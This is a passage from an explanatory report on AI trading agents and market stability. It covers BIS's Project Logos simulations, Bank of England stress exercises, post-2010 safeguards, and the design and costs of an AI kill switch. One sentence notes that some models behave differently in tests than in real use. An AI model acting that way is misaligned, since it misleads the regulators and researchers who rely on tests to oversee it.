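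The group designed these steps for firms, but a firm could not complete the second because each broker sees only its own customers. Members also proposed standard reports of AI incidents and voluntary sharing of systems' outputs. The minutes record members' views, not Bank or FCA policy.

### Simulations by central banks

In January 2026, a parliamentary committee accused British authorities of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank of England disagreed and said it was running scenario analysis and simulations that would focus on herding in a stressed market, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

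One of these simulations is Project Logos. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, launched it on 4 June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, alongside managers that follow fixed rules. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the researchers want to learn how the models interpret information, divide money between assets and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. They also aim to examine how agents amplify stress and to try out interventions, according to the BIS's *Project Logos* poster.

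The rule-based managers are useful because they allow a direct comparison with the older kind of software that language models would replace. However, portfolio managers decide what to own over a longer period, whereas most of the damage in a flash crash happens within minutes. A market that looks stable when agents adjust their portfolios once a week might be unstable when they can sell at any moment.

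The agents in Logos are also the researchers' own, and real operators use different prompts, tools and limits. Breeden also cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. In late November, Business Quarter described the project as still in progress, so its results cannot yet support either the warnings or the reassurances.

### Testing firms together

The Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario exercises already address part of the problem. The Bank gives many firms the same hypothetical crisis and asks what they would do. It then works out the combined effect of their responses, tells the firms and asks again.

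Suppose 20 firms each plan to sell £500 million of government bonds, and each expects its sale to barely move the price. The Bank adds up the plans and finds sales of £10 billion, enough to push prices down sharply. In the next round, some firms have to sell more because their losses have grown, while others see a bargain and buy. The exercise captures how firms react to one another's reactions, which a firm's own test cannot.

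The Bank completed the first such exercise in 2024 with about 50 firms and is now running a second, on private markets. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the discussions, that turmoil caused by AI is one option for the next exercise but that the Bank has not made a decision. An exercise on AI could also focus on a collapse in the share prices of AI companies or a wave of cyberattacks, but neither scenario would test how trading agents respond to one another.

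An exercise that tested language-model agents would require firms to run them. A manager can describe what the firm would do after a 10 per cent fall, but cannot reliably say what its agent would do. The Bank could send every firm the same prices and news, collect the agents' orders, calculate the new price and send it back, perhaps 50 times in an hour. Firms could keep their models and prompts secret because the Bank would need only the orders.

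This test would come closer than any current one to showing how real agents behave together, because the Bank would be testing the agents that firms use rather than those a researcher thinks they might use. It would still leave out foreign firms that declined to join, and small investors' agents unless brokers and AI companies took part. The Bank would also need to run the test more than once, since the same agents could behave differently the next day.

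### Market-wide safeguards since 2010

If nobody can rule out a crash beforehand, much depends on the safeguards that act during one. American regulators added several after May 2010.

| Safeguard | In force | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses in single stocks | June 2010 | Large falls in individual shares |
| Ban on stub quotes | December 2010 | Trades at one cent or $100,000 |
| Broker controls under Rule 15c3-5 | July 2011 | Orders that nobody checks |
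| Market-wide halts at 7, 13 and 20 per cent | April 2013 | A broad and rapid fall |
| Price bands for single stocks | From April 2013 | Trades far from recent prices |

The market already had trading halts before the 2010 crash, but the first required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow and did not apply after 2:30 p.m. The crash began to steepen at 2:41. The S&P 500 was at one point that afternoon down more than 8 per cent from the previous day's close, which would have stopped trading for 15 minutes under the present rules.

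The new market-wide trading halt was first used in March 2020, when fear of the pandemic triggered it on four days. The following year, a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members had helped run the system they were judging, and nobody can know how the market would have behaved on those days without a halt. Still, trading resumed each time and the market kept functioning.

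European and British rules instead require each exchange to be able to pause trading after a large price move. A market-wide halt would therefore be a bigger change in London than in New York.

Price moves trigger all these pauses, whoever is trading. This makes the pauses simple and fair, and they require no information about AI, but they begin only after prices have moved. In the crash simulation, the American price band never stopped the fall that followed a false headline.

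### A stop for faulty AI models

Breeden also asked, as a question for research rather than a firm proposal, whether a guardrail like a circuit breaker or kill switch could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

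The word "faulty" could be a problem because an interaction failure can happen without any model being faulty, and an official who waited for proof of a fault would wait too long. A workable trigger would have to depend on what agents are doing together, such as an unusually large share of them selling the same asset while its price falls.

It would also have to act automatically, because a flash crash could be over before officials found out which agents at several firms were selling, decided that this was dangerous and contacted everyone concerned.

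An automatic stop that applies only to AI agents requires a way to identify their orders. European rules already require firms to identify in their order records the algorithm responsible for a trade. But this identifier does not show whether the algorithm is a language model, which company made the model, or whether a person using an ordinary trading app followed an agent's advice. Regulators could require a label with this information, but an operator who expected a stop would have a reason to pass the agent's decisions through conventional software without the label.

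False alarms are another difficulty. A US trading year has about 98,000 minutes, so a detector that checks the market every minute and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks will stop trading by mistake about once a year. If AI causes a real meltdown once every ten years, about ten stops in eleven will be false. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but might miss the meltdown.

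Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public goals. An agent could, for example, count any extra fall in the price as a cost and so sell more slowly. That would address the externality directly, but few operators would choose such an agent unless a rule required everyone to use one.

A more modest step would be to require each firm's system to have an automatic freeze, like the one that worked in the crash simulation. Firms subject to RTS 6 already need order limits and a kill function, so the freeze would add to familiar controls. Regulators would not need to recognise AI trading in real time, and a false alarm would stop one firm's agents instead of the whole market.

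### What a halt costs

A trading halt prevents panic selling, but it also stops investors who are trying to reduce their risk. A market that typically moves 1 per cent a day moves about 0.2 per cent in 15 minutes. At a rate of 5 per cent a day, it moves about 1 per cent in the same time, so an investor who holds $1 billion of shares and cannot hedge during a 15-minute halt could easily gain or lose $10 million before trading restarts.

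Trading halts can also spread the disruption they are meant to contain. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Arbitrageurs could not safely buy an underpriced fund and sell the shares it held if some of those shares had stopped trading. Many funds fell far below the value of their holdings, much as the prices of SPY and the E-mini diverged in 2010. Halting only AI agents would have a similar effect if those agents were doing the arbitrage or buying underpriced assets.

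Some members of the advisory group saw the same problem outside the stock market. They questioned whether a kill switch could unintentionally disrupt critical functions, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February. For example, if a bank used one AI system both to trade and to make payments, switching it off would stop both.

In a 1994 model, the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed that traders who fear being locked in by a trading halt will sell sooner, which can make prices more volatile. China appeared to provide an example in January 2016. Its new rules paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. On 7 January the market reached the first limit soon after opening and the second within minutes of restarting, so the trading day lasted less than half an hour. The authorities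 suspended the rules the next day. China's currency was also weakening that week, so the halts may not explain all of the selling, but the two limits were so close together that anyone who hadn't sold before the first halt had good reason to hurry when trading resumed.

AI agents could make this rush stronger. An agent that can read the exchange's rules can work out how close the market is to a halt, and thousands of agents may reach the same conclusion at the same time. A hidden or randomly varied threshold would make the calculation harder, but it would leave ordinary investors less sure when they can trade.

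The length of a pause also matters. In May 2010, a five-second pause seemed to be enough for fast traders to return. An agent that decides every four minutes would usually make no decisions in that time. A 15-minute halt gives it three or four chances to look for more news and gives a person time to overrule it. But if the agents read the same false report again, they may all queue to sell when the market reopens.

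Trading can also move elsewhere. Subrahmanyam's model also includes traders who leave a halted market for a smaller one, where their sales may move prices further. If London stopped AI agents but New York did not, a fund could sell American futures to offset the risk on its British shares. Cryptocurrency exchanges operate around the clock, often outside any national halt. A single rule for the main markets would close most of these routes, but their supervisors would have to agree within minutes on when to use it.
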